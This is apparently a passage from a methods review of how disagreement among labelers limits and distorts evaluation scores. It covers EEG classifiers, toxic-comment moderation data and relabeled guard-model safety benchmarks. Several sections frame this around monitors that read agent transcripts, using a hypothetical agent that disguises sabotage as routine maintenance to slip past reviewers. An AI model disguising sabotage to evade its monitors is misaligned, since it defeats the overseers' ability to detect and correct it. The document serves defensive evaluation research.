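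In at least one medical task, a model has scored well above the rate at which experts agree. By 2020, the best models for sorting brain-wave recordings (EEGs) into normal and abnormal had reached 89.8% accuracy on a standard test. Some researchers suspected a ceiling near 90% because experts agreed at about that rate. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024), in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, then reached 99.0%. A common approach had been to cut each recording into short windows and average the results, which can hide a brief abnormality. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a second model to combine the results. Their system caught 98.1% of abnormal recordings, up from 81.3% for the previous best.

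A monitor that reads a long transcript in chunks and averages its suspicion scores could miss a single act of sabotage for the same reason. The belief in a ceiling also persists. Zhu and colleagues described their 86.7% accuracy on a larger and more varied dataset as close to the ceiling assumed from disagreement between raters.

### Shared blind spots

All of this assumes that labelers make different mistakes. If they make the same ones, agreement can be high even though many labels are wrong.

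Suppose that in 10% of transcripts an agent disguises sabotage as routine maintenance, and each labeler notices it only 20% of the time. On the other 90% of transcripts, each labeler is right 99% of the time. Compare a perfect monitor with one that misses all of the disguised sabotage but gets everything else right:

| | Match with a random labeler | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 95.0% | 91.1% |
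| Perfect monitor | 91.1% | 100% |
| Monitor that misses disguised sabotage | 97.1% | 90.0% |

The perfect monitor gets the lowest score, and the monitor that misses all the disguised sabotage gets the highest. Collecting more labels from the same kind of people wouldn't help, because a large panel's majority vote would be wrong on nearly every disguised case, and the flawed monitor would match it almost perfectly.

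A monitor that learned from the same labelers may repeat their errors. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found evidence that models pick up annotators' habits. On three language datasets, models performed better when the input identified the annotator who had produced each example.

High agreement can also hide differences in how people and models apply a scale. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) first used one human and one language model as annotators, then replaced the model with a second human. On the yes-or-no question of whether a response had made a correction, kappa was 0.76 for the human and the model and 0.68 for the two humans, a difference of about one answer among the 25 responses. This comparison did not show that the model never used two of the five labels in 50 judgments on the full five-point scale.

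Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) distinguishes reliability, which is whether repeated ratings agree, from validity, which is whether they measure the right thing. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. To find a blind spot that the labelers share, a team needs information they didn't have, such as a record of which transcripts contain sabotage that the team planted.

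### Certifying that a model is better than people

When the labels are imperfect, a developer may want to show that a monitor is more accurate than the people who labeled its test set. Xu and colleagues do this without true labels by comparing an upper limit on human accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

The human limit comes from agreement:

$$\text{average human accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{average agreement over all pairs of labelers}}$$

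Two people must agree whenever they are both right. If one person being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives the formula. (The average includes each labeler paired with themselves, at 100% agreement, which makes the limit looser for small panels.)

The model's limit is simply its agreement with the combined label, such as the majority vote:

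$$\text{agreement with the majority label} \;\le\; \text{model's true accuracy}$$

This requires the model to be at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one when the majority is wrong. For yes-or-no questions, it has to answer correctly at least half of the questions the majority gets wrong. The model then loses at least as much credit for being right when the majority is wrong as it gains for repeating the majority's mistakes.

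Even if the lower limit on a model's accuracy is above the upper limit on human accuracy, the gap could be due to sampling error. Suppose five labelers are each independently right 90% of the time. Their average agreement, including self-pairs, is 85.6%, so the upper limit on their accuracy is √0.856, or 92.5%. A monitor with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors would match the majority on 94.2% of cases, which is above that limit. But with the sampling formula that Xu and colleagues use, it would take about 15,000 transcripts to show with 95% confidence that the monitor is more accurate than the labelers. For a perfect monitor, it would take about 1,000.

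Xu and colleagues applied the method to published models for classifying sentiment and for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. Under their assumptions, several of the models were very likely better than the average annotator.

The assumption about the model fails in the blind-spot example. With a large panel, the human upper limit is √0.950, or 97.5%, and the flawed monitor matches the majority on nearly 100% of transcripts. The monitor would therefore count as better than people under this method, even though its true accuracy is 90.0% and theirs is 91.1%. This seems like a serious weakness in the method when monitors are trained on human labels, because they are likely to get the same cases wrong as the majority.

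### The discrepancy ratio

Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, compare the model with the labelers more directly:

$$\text{discrepancy ratio} = \frac{\text{average disagreement between the model and each labeler}}{\text{average disagreement between pairs of labelers}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the model agrees with the labelers more than they agree with each other. For the two labelers who are each right 90% of the time, a perfect model has a ratio of 10/18, or 0.56. Lovchinsky and colleagues used the ratio on two medical imaging tasks and reported that their models outperformed even the best human experts in the data.

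*Learn2Agree* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses a version based on kappa instead of disagreement, so scores above 1 are good. A model trained on majority votes scored 1.04 on recordings of body movements but only 0.76 on bone X-rays. The formula passes each kappa through an S-shaped curve before averaging, which narrows the range of scores. If both answers are equally common, even a perfect model would score only about 1.05 against the labelers who are right 90% of the time, so 1.04 is a bigger lead than it looks.

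Either ratio is a valid comparison of accuracy only if the labelers' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the model's. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 1 or better on average, even if that answer is wrong. In the blind-spot example, the perfect monitor's discrepancy ratio is 8.9/5.0, or about 1.8, and the flawed monitor's is 2.9/5.0, or 0.58. The flawed monitor looks almost as good as a perfect model did with independent labelers.

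### What agreement predicts

Agreement does help predict how well models will score. Across all the systems Boguslav and Cohen examined, including those that scored above the annotators' agreement, agreement and performance had a correlation of 0.51. The correlation was 0.48 in the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, who suspect that this relationship is part of why the belief in a ceiling has lasted.

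The same pattern shows up for individual annotators. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models that try to predict each annotator's own answers. The more an annotator disagreed with the others, the worse the predictions were. Having fewer labels from an annotator had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected it to make predictions worse.

Low agreement between labelers also makes it harder to tell good systems from bad ones. *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an expert almost always needs highly certain reference answers to get a high score. A mediocre score on a test set whose labelers often disagreed is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is mediocre.

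Another legitimate use of agreement is to estimate how noisy the labels are, as *When annotators disagree* does to train models on imperfect data. If labelers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 82% agreement implies each is right 90% of the time. In the blind-spot example, the same calculation overestimates the labelers' accuracy, giving 97.4% when they are right 91.1% of the time.

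A developer who wants to use labeler agreement as a bound therefore has to say what it bounds. In the blind-spot example, with 95.0% agreement, the highest rate at which a monitor could match a randomly chosen labeler is between 95.0% and 97.4%, provided that the monitor sees what the labelers saw and the labelers answered independently. The agreement rate does not limit how often a monitor can be right about the sabotage.

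## Toxic comments and the score of an ideal classifier

Labelers disagree partly because they have lasting differences of opinion and partly because they make slips or change their minds. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the slips from comment moderation data, then calculated how an ideal classifier would score against the remaining opinions.

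Gordon and colleagues' main dataset comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and contains 1.8 million online comments. Between four and ten people marked each comment as toxic or not. The best published classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.95 against the majority answers, so the task looked nearly solved. Yet critics kept finding obvious mistakes in such systems. Gordon and colleagues attributed this mismatch to the majority labels. If six people in ten find a comment toxic, a classifier that removes it gets full credit, even though four in ten would object.

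### Separating opinions from slips

A person's *primary label* for a comment is the answer they would give most often if they labeled it many times, paying attention and not remembering earlier answers. The *flip probability*, f, is the chance that a single label from that person differs from their primary label.

Nobody can observe primary labels directly, but people who label the same comment twice provide a clue. Their two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so the self-disagreement rate r is

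$$r = 2f(1-f), \quad\text{which gives}\quad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Jigsaw's data include 100,696 repeated labels. Flips are probably more common on contested comments, so Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments by their share of toxic votes, in five-point steps, and estimated f for each group. In the group with 55% to 60% toxic votes, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. For that group, f = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.291))/2 = 0.1767, which the paper truncates to 0.176.

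By comparison, two different people would disagree 48% of the time on a comment with a six-to-four split (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The subtraction rule from *What Does Disagreement Mean?* therefore attributes 18.9 percentage points of this to lasting differences of opinion. The other 29.1 points would appear even if one person did all the labeling.

The formula assumes that everyone in a group flips equally often. If half the annotators never flipped and the other half flipped 40% of the time, the true average would be 20%, but the formula would give 14%.

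Flip rates also seem to vary a lot between projects. The average for Jigsaw was 12.2%. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French comments, the main annotator relabeled 500 items and gave the same answer 97% to 98% of the time, which implies a flip probability of about 1%. That annotator marked nearly 10% of cases as "maybe", which may have kept some doubtful comments from becoming flips.

### Correcting a six-to-four split

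Suppose a share p* of people have "toxic" as their primary label. The earlier formula for flipped labels then gives the share of toxic votes, p:

$$p = (1-f)\,p^* + f\,(1-p^*), \quad\text{so}\quad p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, p* is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or 0.654. The correction turns a 60/40 split of votes into about a 65/35 split of opinions. If f is larger than the minority's share of the votes, the formula gives the minority a negative share, and Gordon and colleagues treat the comment as unanimous.

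Their own worked example for this comment reports 54% toxic and 28% not toxic, with 18% left over as non-primary labels. The difference is that 65/35 describes people and 54/28 describes votes. Only 82.4% of votes match the voter's primary label, and multiplying 65.4% and 34.6% by 0.824 gives 53.9% and 28.5%. The full breakdown of votes is:

| | Voter's primary label is "toxic" | Voter's primary label is "not toxic" |
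|---|---|---|
| Vote matches it | 53.9% | 28.5% |
| Vote is a flip | 11.5% | 6.1% |

The toxic votes are the 53.9% in the top left and the 6.1% in the bottom right, which add up to the original 60%.

To build a new test set, Gordon and colleagues draw ten labels per comment with weights of 54, 28 and 18, then discard the non-primary ones. The remaining labels again split about 65/35, so the two versions agree. A contested comment like this one keeps only about eight of its ten labels, while a comment on which nobody flips keeps all ten, so the final score gives slightly more weight to clear cases.

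### How the ideal classifier scores

The ideal classifier always gives the majority label. It scores perfectly against majority labels, but much worse against individual opinions:

| Test labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual votes, uncorrected | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Corrected, using repeated labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Corrected, without repeated labels | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.623 |

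The recall of 0.494 means that about half of all "toxic" opinions are about comments that most people find acceptable, so a classifier that follows the majority has to miss them.

The published figures are enough to work out the rest of the table of hits and misses. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that the usual AUC of a yes-or-no classifier is the average of its recall and its specificity. An AUC of 0.734 and a recall of 0.494 therefore imply a specificity of 0.974. Combined with the precision, this means that about 15% of the corrected labels are "toxic". The ideal classifier's accuracy is about 90%. Of the ten or so opinions in every 100 that its output doesn't match, roughly eight come from people who find a comment toxic when most others don't, and two from people who don't find it toxic when most others do.

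Gordon and colleagues ran the same analysis on four other tasks, using accuracy as the metric:

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Which meaning a word has in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| What a small image shows (CIFAR-10H) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| How adult a web page is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Whether a news article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |

They conclude that disagreement limits social tasks much more than classic machine learning tasks. The ideal classifier has almost the same accuracy on toxic comments (90%) as on images, but the baselines differ. Never flagging a comment already matches 85% of opinions, while guessing among ten equally common kinds of image is right 10% of the time. Relative to these baselines, the ideal classifier's skill is only about 35% for toxic comments, compared with 90% for images.

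The image figure may be too low. The uncorrected score should be the average share of votes for the most popular answer, and Jeong and colleagues estimate that share at 95.4% for the same dataset, not 90.1%. Gordon and colleagues don't say why so many labels disagreed with the majority in their version.

### How reliable is the correction?

Three of the other four datasets have no repeated labels, so Gordon and colleagues estimated the flip probability another way. They trained a model, like those used to recommend films, that predicts each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators. If the model predicted every primary label correctly, its only errors would come from flips, so they used its error rate as the flip probability.

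A real model also makes its own mistakes. On Jigsaw comments it hadn't seen, its error rate was 22.2%, far above the 12.2% flip rate from repeated labels. Gordon and colleagues therefore used its error rate on its training data, 16.3%, which is closer. They justify this unusual choice mainly by how well it matches the other estimate.

The estimate of the ideal classifier's recall depends more on the choice of method than on sampling error. Sampling error in the repeated labels gives a range of 0.477 to 0.496, but switching to the recommendation model raises the estimate to 0.623.

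Gordon and colleagues also tested the correction directly. They found 2,662 cases, across 577 Jigsaw comments, in which one person had labeled the same comment at least three times. They treated each person's most common answer as the true primary label. They then kept only one random answer per person, applied the correction, and checked whether the ideal classifier's scores moved toward those it would get against the true primary labels.

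The correction moved the scores in the right direction but closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUC. The estimated flip probability was 11.2%, close to the observed 10.1%, so a bad estimate of flips doesn't seem to be the main problem. If the correction fell equally short on the full dataset, the ideal classifier's AUC would be about 0.80, not 0.734. This is only a rough guess, because comments that someone labeled three times may be unusual.

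### Is 0.734 really the highest possible AUC?

Gordon and colleagues also tested a real model, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network for text) with a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. Its AUC was 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 after the correction. With guessing at 0.5 as the reference, its skill is

$$\frac{0.726-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.45 \quad\text{against perfection, and}\quad \frac{0.726-0.5}{0.734-0.5} = 0.97 \quad\text{against the ideal classifier.}$$

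So the model looks either mediocre or almost unbeatable. Gordon and colleagues describe the ideal classifier's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve, and they recommend normalizing by them when comparing tasks. If they are right, the higher figure is the one to use. (Simply dividing 0.726 by 0.734 would give 99%, but the same division would give a coin flip 68%.)

A classifier that gives every comment its majority label has the highest possible accuracy, because no other answer matches more people. This is not true of recall, since flagging every comment gives 100%, or of AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. A yes-or-no classifier ranks all the comments it clears equally, whether nobody objects to them or 45% of people do. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) restates the standard result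 that ranking cases by their true probability gives the highest AUC.

An invented set of 100 comments with one opinion's worth of weight each shows how much this can matter:

| Comments | Share of people who find them toxic | "Toxic" opinions | "Not toxic" opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 22 | 35% | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| 68 | 0% | 0 | 68 |

The majority classifier flags only the first ten comments. Its precision is 77%, its recall is 50% and its AUC is 0.74, almost exactly as on the Jigsaw data. Here is how it compares with other approaches:

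| | ROC AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0.50 | 85% |
| Flag what most people find toxic | 0.74 | 90% |
| Flag what at least a third find toxic | 0.90 | 83% |
| Rank by the share who find it toxic | 0.94 | – |

The majority classifier's AUC is far from the best even among yes-or-no classifiers. Flagging the middle group as well raises recall from 50% to 100% and lowers specificity only from 97% to 80%. The formula for balanced error from Ushio and colleagues implies that the best cutoff for a yes-or-no classifier's AUC is the base rate, about 15% here, rather than one half.

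The true Jigsaw ceiling depends on how opinions are spread within the flagged and cleared comments. If all the flagged comments were equally contested, and so were all the cleared ones, ranking comments within each group would not improve the score, and the ceiling would be 0.734. At the other extreme, if every comment were either unanimous or evenly split, the published figures would require about 5% of comments to be unanimously toxic, 20% to be evenly split and 75% to be unanimously acceptable, and the ceiling would be 0.96. The LSTM therefore achieves between 49% and 97% of the attainable skill. Applying a soft-label estimator to the corrected votes could narrow this range.

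The LSTM's other scores suggest it had plenty of room to improve. Its recall after the correction was 0.499, about the same as the ideal classifier's 0.494, but its precision was only 0.514, compared with the ideal classifier's 0.774. For about the same number of hits, it raised about three times as many false alarms. AUC barely reflects this difference because, like the Peirce score, it penalizes false alarms only lightly when positives are rare.

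Gordon and colleagues also don't say whether the corrected figure of 0.726 uses the LSTM's graded scores or yes-or-no verdicts. The LSTM's AUC of 0.973 on majority labels must come from graded scores, because a yes-or-no classifier with its recall of 0.827 couldn't exceed 0.914. If the corrected figure also uses graded scores, 0.734 is the wrong ceiling for it. If it uses yes-or-no verdicts, part of the drop from 0.973 comes from discarding the graded scores rather than from disagreement between people.

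### Should a moderator follow one policy or many opinions?

The corrected scores measure how many people would agree with each decision. A platform that enforces a written rule may care instead about whether each decision follows the rule. Suppose the rule in the invented example is to remove any comment that at least a third of people find toxic. A classifier that follows this rule perfectly removes 32 comments and is 100% accurate by the platform's standard, but it matches only 83% of individual opinions, fewer than it would match by removing nothing.

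Much of the research since 2021 has favored keeping individual annotators' opinions. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because two different labels can both be reasonable, and reserves "error" for things like lapses of attention. In *ToxiREX* (2026), Schouten, Markov and Vossen examined apparent disagreements about Reddit comments and found that they often reflected defensible readings. Members of a targeted community can also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that a single label for a whole community hides the range of views within it.

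A majority vote can also give the wrong people the most influence. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that people differ in how much they know about a case and how much the decision affects them. The correction by Gordon and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it gives each annotator one vote. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this disadvantages minorities, and suggest letting the affected community decide how to weigh its members' views.

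The main argument for a single policy is that the platform has to either remove a comment or keep it, and a model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split doesn't settle which. Many disagreements also seem to be about where to draw the line, which a policy can specify. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators marked the words that had led them to call a post hateful or merely offensive. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73% had marked substantially overlapping words, so they had judged the same evidence differently.

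A written policy doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement among annotators, and another in which Reddit moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.50 among annotators who all sorted tweets into hateful, offensive or neutral.

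A classifier that follows one policy well can get a low score on labels made for another, even if no annotator made a mistake. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators relabeled existing datasets under the paper's own definition of hate speech, and the new labels generally agreed poorly with the old ones. The English and French datasets seemed to use narrower definitions, while the Greek one covered offensive speech more broadly.

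The wording of the question also affects how annotators answer. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about the features and applying the rule afterward. The annotators in *ToxiREX* recorded what a comment implied, about whom, and the author's attitude toward it. A platform can then map those answers onto its own definition of toxicity without collecting new labels.

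### What later work adds to the method

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) generalizes the original idea. It treats each annotator's view of a case as a shared value plus a personal deviation, and separately models how reliably the annotator expresses that view. A single correct label makes sense when the personal deviations are small, but averaging hides real differences between annotators when they are large.

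*What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows why ordinary labels aren't enough to tell why people disagree. An even split could mean that everyone is guessing, that half of the people firmly hold each view, or that nobody has a view but everyone had to choose. The right response is to reduce the noise in the first case, tailor decisions to different people in the second, and ask for more information in the third. Repeated labels from the same people separate firm disagreement from the other two cases, and a "can't say" option identifies the third. In simulations, a rule that used only single forced-choice labels picked the right response about as often as chance, while adding both kinds of data made its choices reliable.

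Evaluation has changed more slowly. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes recent shared tasks that score models on how closely they predict the spread of labels and how often they get individual annotators' answers wrong. But Plank found in 2022 that most papers proposing new methods for handling label variation still scored those methods against a single correct answer. In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues wrote that the field had no good way to grade a single decision except by comparing it with the combined label. The corrected scores offer one by counting how many people each decision would satisfy.

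Better training methods haven't removed the difficulty. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared models trained on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's answers separately. Neither alternative to majority labels improved accuracy on posts near the boundary between hateful and offensive. The predictions of the model trained on separate answers were suitably uncertain on those posts, which would help if a platform sent uncertain cases to a person.

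Misbehavior monitors usually resemble the single-policy case, because whether an agent broke its operator's rules doesn't depend on the annotator's preferences. An annotator who overlooks hidden sabotage is wrong, and counting that annotator's label as one of several correct ones would make the estimated ceiling too low.

If an operator sets a vague rule, such as one forbidding "unnecessary" access to files, two careful reviewers may disagree about the same transcript every time they read it. The operator can look for the cause of disagreements by asking reviewers to label some transcripts twice, a few weeks apart. Reviewers who contradict themselves probably need more time or clearer transcripts. If they are consistent but disagree with each other, the operator needs to rewrite the rule.

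## Guard-model benchmarks whose labels were checked again

Developers compare guard models on a handful of public benchmarks, where scores often differ by only a fraction of a percentage point. In 2026 several groups relabeled some of the items in these benchmarks. They disputed many of the original labels, but the number depended heavily on which items they rechecked and which rule they applied.

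### How public benchmarks get their labels

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) tested a small guard on nine public benchmarks. SimpleSafetyTests contains only clear-cut prompts, HarmBench contains attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards, and XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Some guards can also answer "controversial", which testers have to convert to safe or harmful before scoring.

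Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that developers usually go with the majority when labelers disagree. They add that two popular datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, provide safe-or-unsafe labels without detailed guidelines. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) instead label prompts by source. They count every prompt from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, as malicious and every prompt from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, as benign.

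The same guard model can do very well on one benchmark and poorly on another. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, lists F1 scores for WildGuard of 99.5% on SimpleSafetyTests, 88.9% on WildGuardTest and 70.8% on ToxicChat, which contains real users' conversations. The low score on ToxicChat could come from hard cases, a labeling rule that WildGuard never learned, or bad labels.

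### Relabeling the uncertain prompts

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabeled part of WildGuardMix. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of its English training prompts, ran them on the rest, and picked prompts to which the classifiers gave an average chance of harm between 35% and 65%. Six students divided up these prompts. For each one, a student wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The students couldn't see the original labels, and they could flag prompts that were nonsensical or too ambiguous. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11% of the annotations, mostly because of these flags, which left labels for 1,275 prompts.

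When the four-point scale was reduced to safe or harmful, the students' labels differed from those in WildGuardMix for 27.5% of the prompts. The students changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Many of the changes involved adversarial prompts, which hide a request behind a story or a role. Of the adversarial prompts, 18.7% went from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts.

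The 27.5% figure can't be taken as the error rate for all of WildGuardMix, because Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose the prompts that their classifiers found hardest, and the new labels contain mistakes too. On prompts that more than one student labeled, the students agreed at a kappa of only 0.55, which corresponds to different answers on at most about 22.5% of prompts. The students therefore disagreed with the old labels only slightly more than with one another.

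If every prompt has a right answer and the mistakes are unrelated, the earlier formulas for random flips give a rough error rate for both the old and new labels. If students disagree with each other on 22.5% of prompts, about 13% of the new labels are wrong. Disagreement of 27.5% with the old labels then implies that about 20% of the old labels on these hard prompts are wrong. If 5% of all WildGuardMix prompts were this hard, those errors would affect only about 1% of the dataset.

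Ferrao and colleagues also checked whether the new labels were more useful. They trained a guard on the same prompts with the old labels and then with the new ones, and its average F1 on held-out tests rose from 80.0% to 81.1%. This is weak evidence that the new labels are better, because models trained on different batches of generated examples in another of their experiments varied by about as much, with a standard deviation of one point.

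Because the selection method ignored the original labels, it could find prompts on which a guard model and the label agree on the wrong answer. But it misses wrong labels on prompts where the three classifiers were confident.

### Reviewing a guard's failures

The developers of HaloGuard chose items differently. They reviewed 1,420 cases in which their own guard had disagreed with an English benchmark label, and sorted them into three groups:

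- 731 (51.5%) were mislabels, where the guard was right and the benchmark was wrong.
- 648 (45.6%) were real errors by the guard.
- 41 (2.9%) were controversial, and the developers left them counted as errors.

Almost all the mislabels were harmless prompts labeled harmful. The developers blamed the label for 77% of the guard's supposed misses but only 3% of its false alarms. These percentages imply that they reviewed roughly 930 misses and 490 false alarms. Correcting the labels raised the smaller HaloGuard model's F1 from 90.9% to 95.3% and lowered its miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

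The reported false positive rate also fell, from 4.3% to 3.2%, which is harder to explain. The developers attribute the drop to missed prompts that were relabeled as safe, which increased the number of safe prompts. To account for the whole drop, that number would have had to grow by about 30%, which is possible only if the benchmark had more than four times as many harmful prompts as safe ones. Averaging over several benchmarks may account for part of the drop.

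A bigger problem is that the developers judged each label against HaloGuard's own "constitution", a written set of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories that they had also used to generate the guard's training data. The labels they overturned included "harmful" for a request for a joke about men and for a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". The label on the joke request could be correct under a benchmark with a stricter rule on demeaning jokes. HaloGuard's rule also excludes plain insults because they don't ask the model to do anything, but a benchmark for toxic language would naturally include them. Some of the 731 mislabels may therefore come from differences between HaloGuard's rules and a benchmark's rather than from label noise.

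The developers were also reviewing their own model, and they don't say who made the decisions or whether the reviewers knew the guard's answers. They did agree that nearly all of the false alarms were the guard's mistakes, and reviewers who only wanted a better score would probably have excused more of them. But a constitution that counts fewer things as harmful than the benchmark does would produce the same pattern, because reviewers following it would excuse misses and confirm false alarms.

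*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) found label errors in the opposite direction, with unsafe replies labeled safe. In its guard system, one language model argues that a reply is unsafe, another defends the reply, both cite passages from a policy, and a third model decides. The paper examines cases where this system disagreed with human labels. In one, the benchmark labeled a reply safe even though it recommended cinnamon and raw egg as a treatment for diabetes. The paper gives examples like this one but no overall error rate.

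CourtGuard's score also depended on the policy it was given. With a safety policy from the industry group MLCommons, one version matched 84.0% of the labels on JailJudge, a benchmark of attempts to get around safeguards. When Suleymanov and colleagues added OpenAI's usage policies, the same version matched 88.7%. The labels and the underlying model were the same, so some of the original errors came from a policy that didn't cover everything the labels did.

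### Why checking only the failures inflates the score

Even a perfect reviewer with no stake in the result will overestimate a guard's accuracy by reviewing only its failures. Suppose a guard is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, the labels are wrong on 50, and 30 of these errors are on the same items:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guard right | 880 | 20 |
| Guard wrong | 70 | 30 |

The guard matches the label on 910 of 1,000 items, 880 where both are right and 30 where both are wrong, so it scores 91%. Its true accuracy is 90%. A reviewer who examines only the 90 disagreements finds and corrects 20 bad labels, which raises the score to 93%. This moves the score further from the true accuracy because the reviewer never checks the 30 items where both are wrong.

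If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the score after the review is always

$$\text{reviewed score} = \text{true accuracy} + \text{share of items on which guard and label are both wrong}$$

The damage therefore depends on how many errors the guard and the labels share. If their errors were unrelated, they would share only about 5 in this example:

| | 30 shared errors | 5 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
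| Score before the review | 91% | 86% |
| Score after the review | 93% | 90.5% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The review clearly helps when there are 5 shared errors but does harm when there are 30. A guard trained by the benchmark's own labelers is likely to share many of their errors.

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. They compare a new test for an infection with an older reference test, then use a third test to settle only the samples where the two disagree. Statisticians criticized the practice in the 1990s because it is biased toward the new test. Each disagreement already counts against the new test, so the extra check can only raise its score or leave it unchanged. Samples where both tests are wrong never get the extra check.

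HaloGuard's developers call their corrected figures a "conservative lower bound" because they left some failures unreviewed and counted the controversial cases as errors. That description ignores cases where the guard and the label agreed but were both wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labeled harmful and 2,000 labeled safe. At HaloGuard's reported rates, the guard misses 95 harmful prompts before the review and about 29 after it, a miss rate of 3.1%. It also passes about 1,914 prompts labeled safe. If 1% of those are actually harmful, the guard has missed another 19, and its miss rate rises to 5.0%.

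The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example with 1,000 items, a reviewer who checked 200 of the 910 agreements would expect to find about seven shared errors. Scaling that count up to all 910 agreements would bring the estimated accuracy back to about 90%, give or take about two points. Reviewers should also judge every item without seeing the guard's answer or the original label.

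### Relabeling nine datasets under one rule

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabeled 32,460 conversations from nine datasets, including WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, under a single scheme with 15 kinds of harm. The resulting dataset is called GuardZoo.

Three language models from different companies first labeled every conversation independently. Mo and colleagues accepted the labels for the 20,133 conversations where all three models' labels matched on both safety and the kinds of harm. Human annotators labeled the other 12,327, using written definitions and examples. They came from a professional team of 20 to 30 people who had passed a qualifying exam, and the project checked samples of new labels every day.

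Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, but language models alone determined 62% of its labels. People reviewed only disagreements, as in HaloGuard's review. If the three models gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the conversations they labeled, about 600 labels would be wrong and no annotator would have seen them.

Mo and colleagues don't report how many labels changed or how often their annotators agreed with each other. A count of changed labels would be hard to interpret anyway, because a label that was correct under the old scheme can change under the new one.

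In their tests, eight existing guards matched 45% to 77% of GuardZoo's safe-or-unsafe labels before any further training. After training on other GuardZoo conversations, all eight matched 87.4% to 89.2%. Some of that gain probably came from practice on similar conversations, but much of it may have come from learning GuardZoo's definition of harm.

The eight trained guards finished within two points of each other, even though they ranged from 0.6 billion to 9 billion parameters. Label errors and ambiguous cases may put the ceiling near 90%, or the guards may have learned the same patterns from the same training labels, as may have happened with Inoshita's emotion classifiers. Having several people independently relabel a random sample of the test set would help distinguish between these explanations.

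### Slips, unclear rules and differing values

Relabeling shows that people disagree but not why. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons: labelers misunderstood the task or made a mistake, the policy was unclear, or the labelers hold different values.

They looked for all three in DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. For each conversation, 123 people rated the safety of the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages, giving 43,050 ratings in total. The dataset also includes the raters' demographic details and a reference label from safety experts for each conversation.

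Instead of asking raters to explain themselves, Oesterling and colleagues worked backward from the ratings:

1. They had a language model note which features were present in each conversation, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject".
2. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted when that person would call a conversation unsafe. A rule might combine two or three features.
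3. They fitted another list to the experts' labels and looked for rules that appeared only on the rater's list.

As a check, the researchers told one language model to treat weapons as safe and then to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered both instructions from the labels alone. The rules are still only an approximation, since they correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of answers in tests on the labels of five language models.

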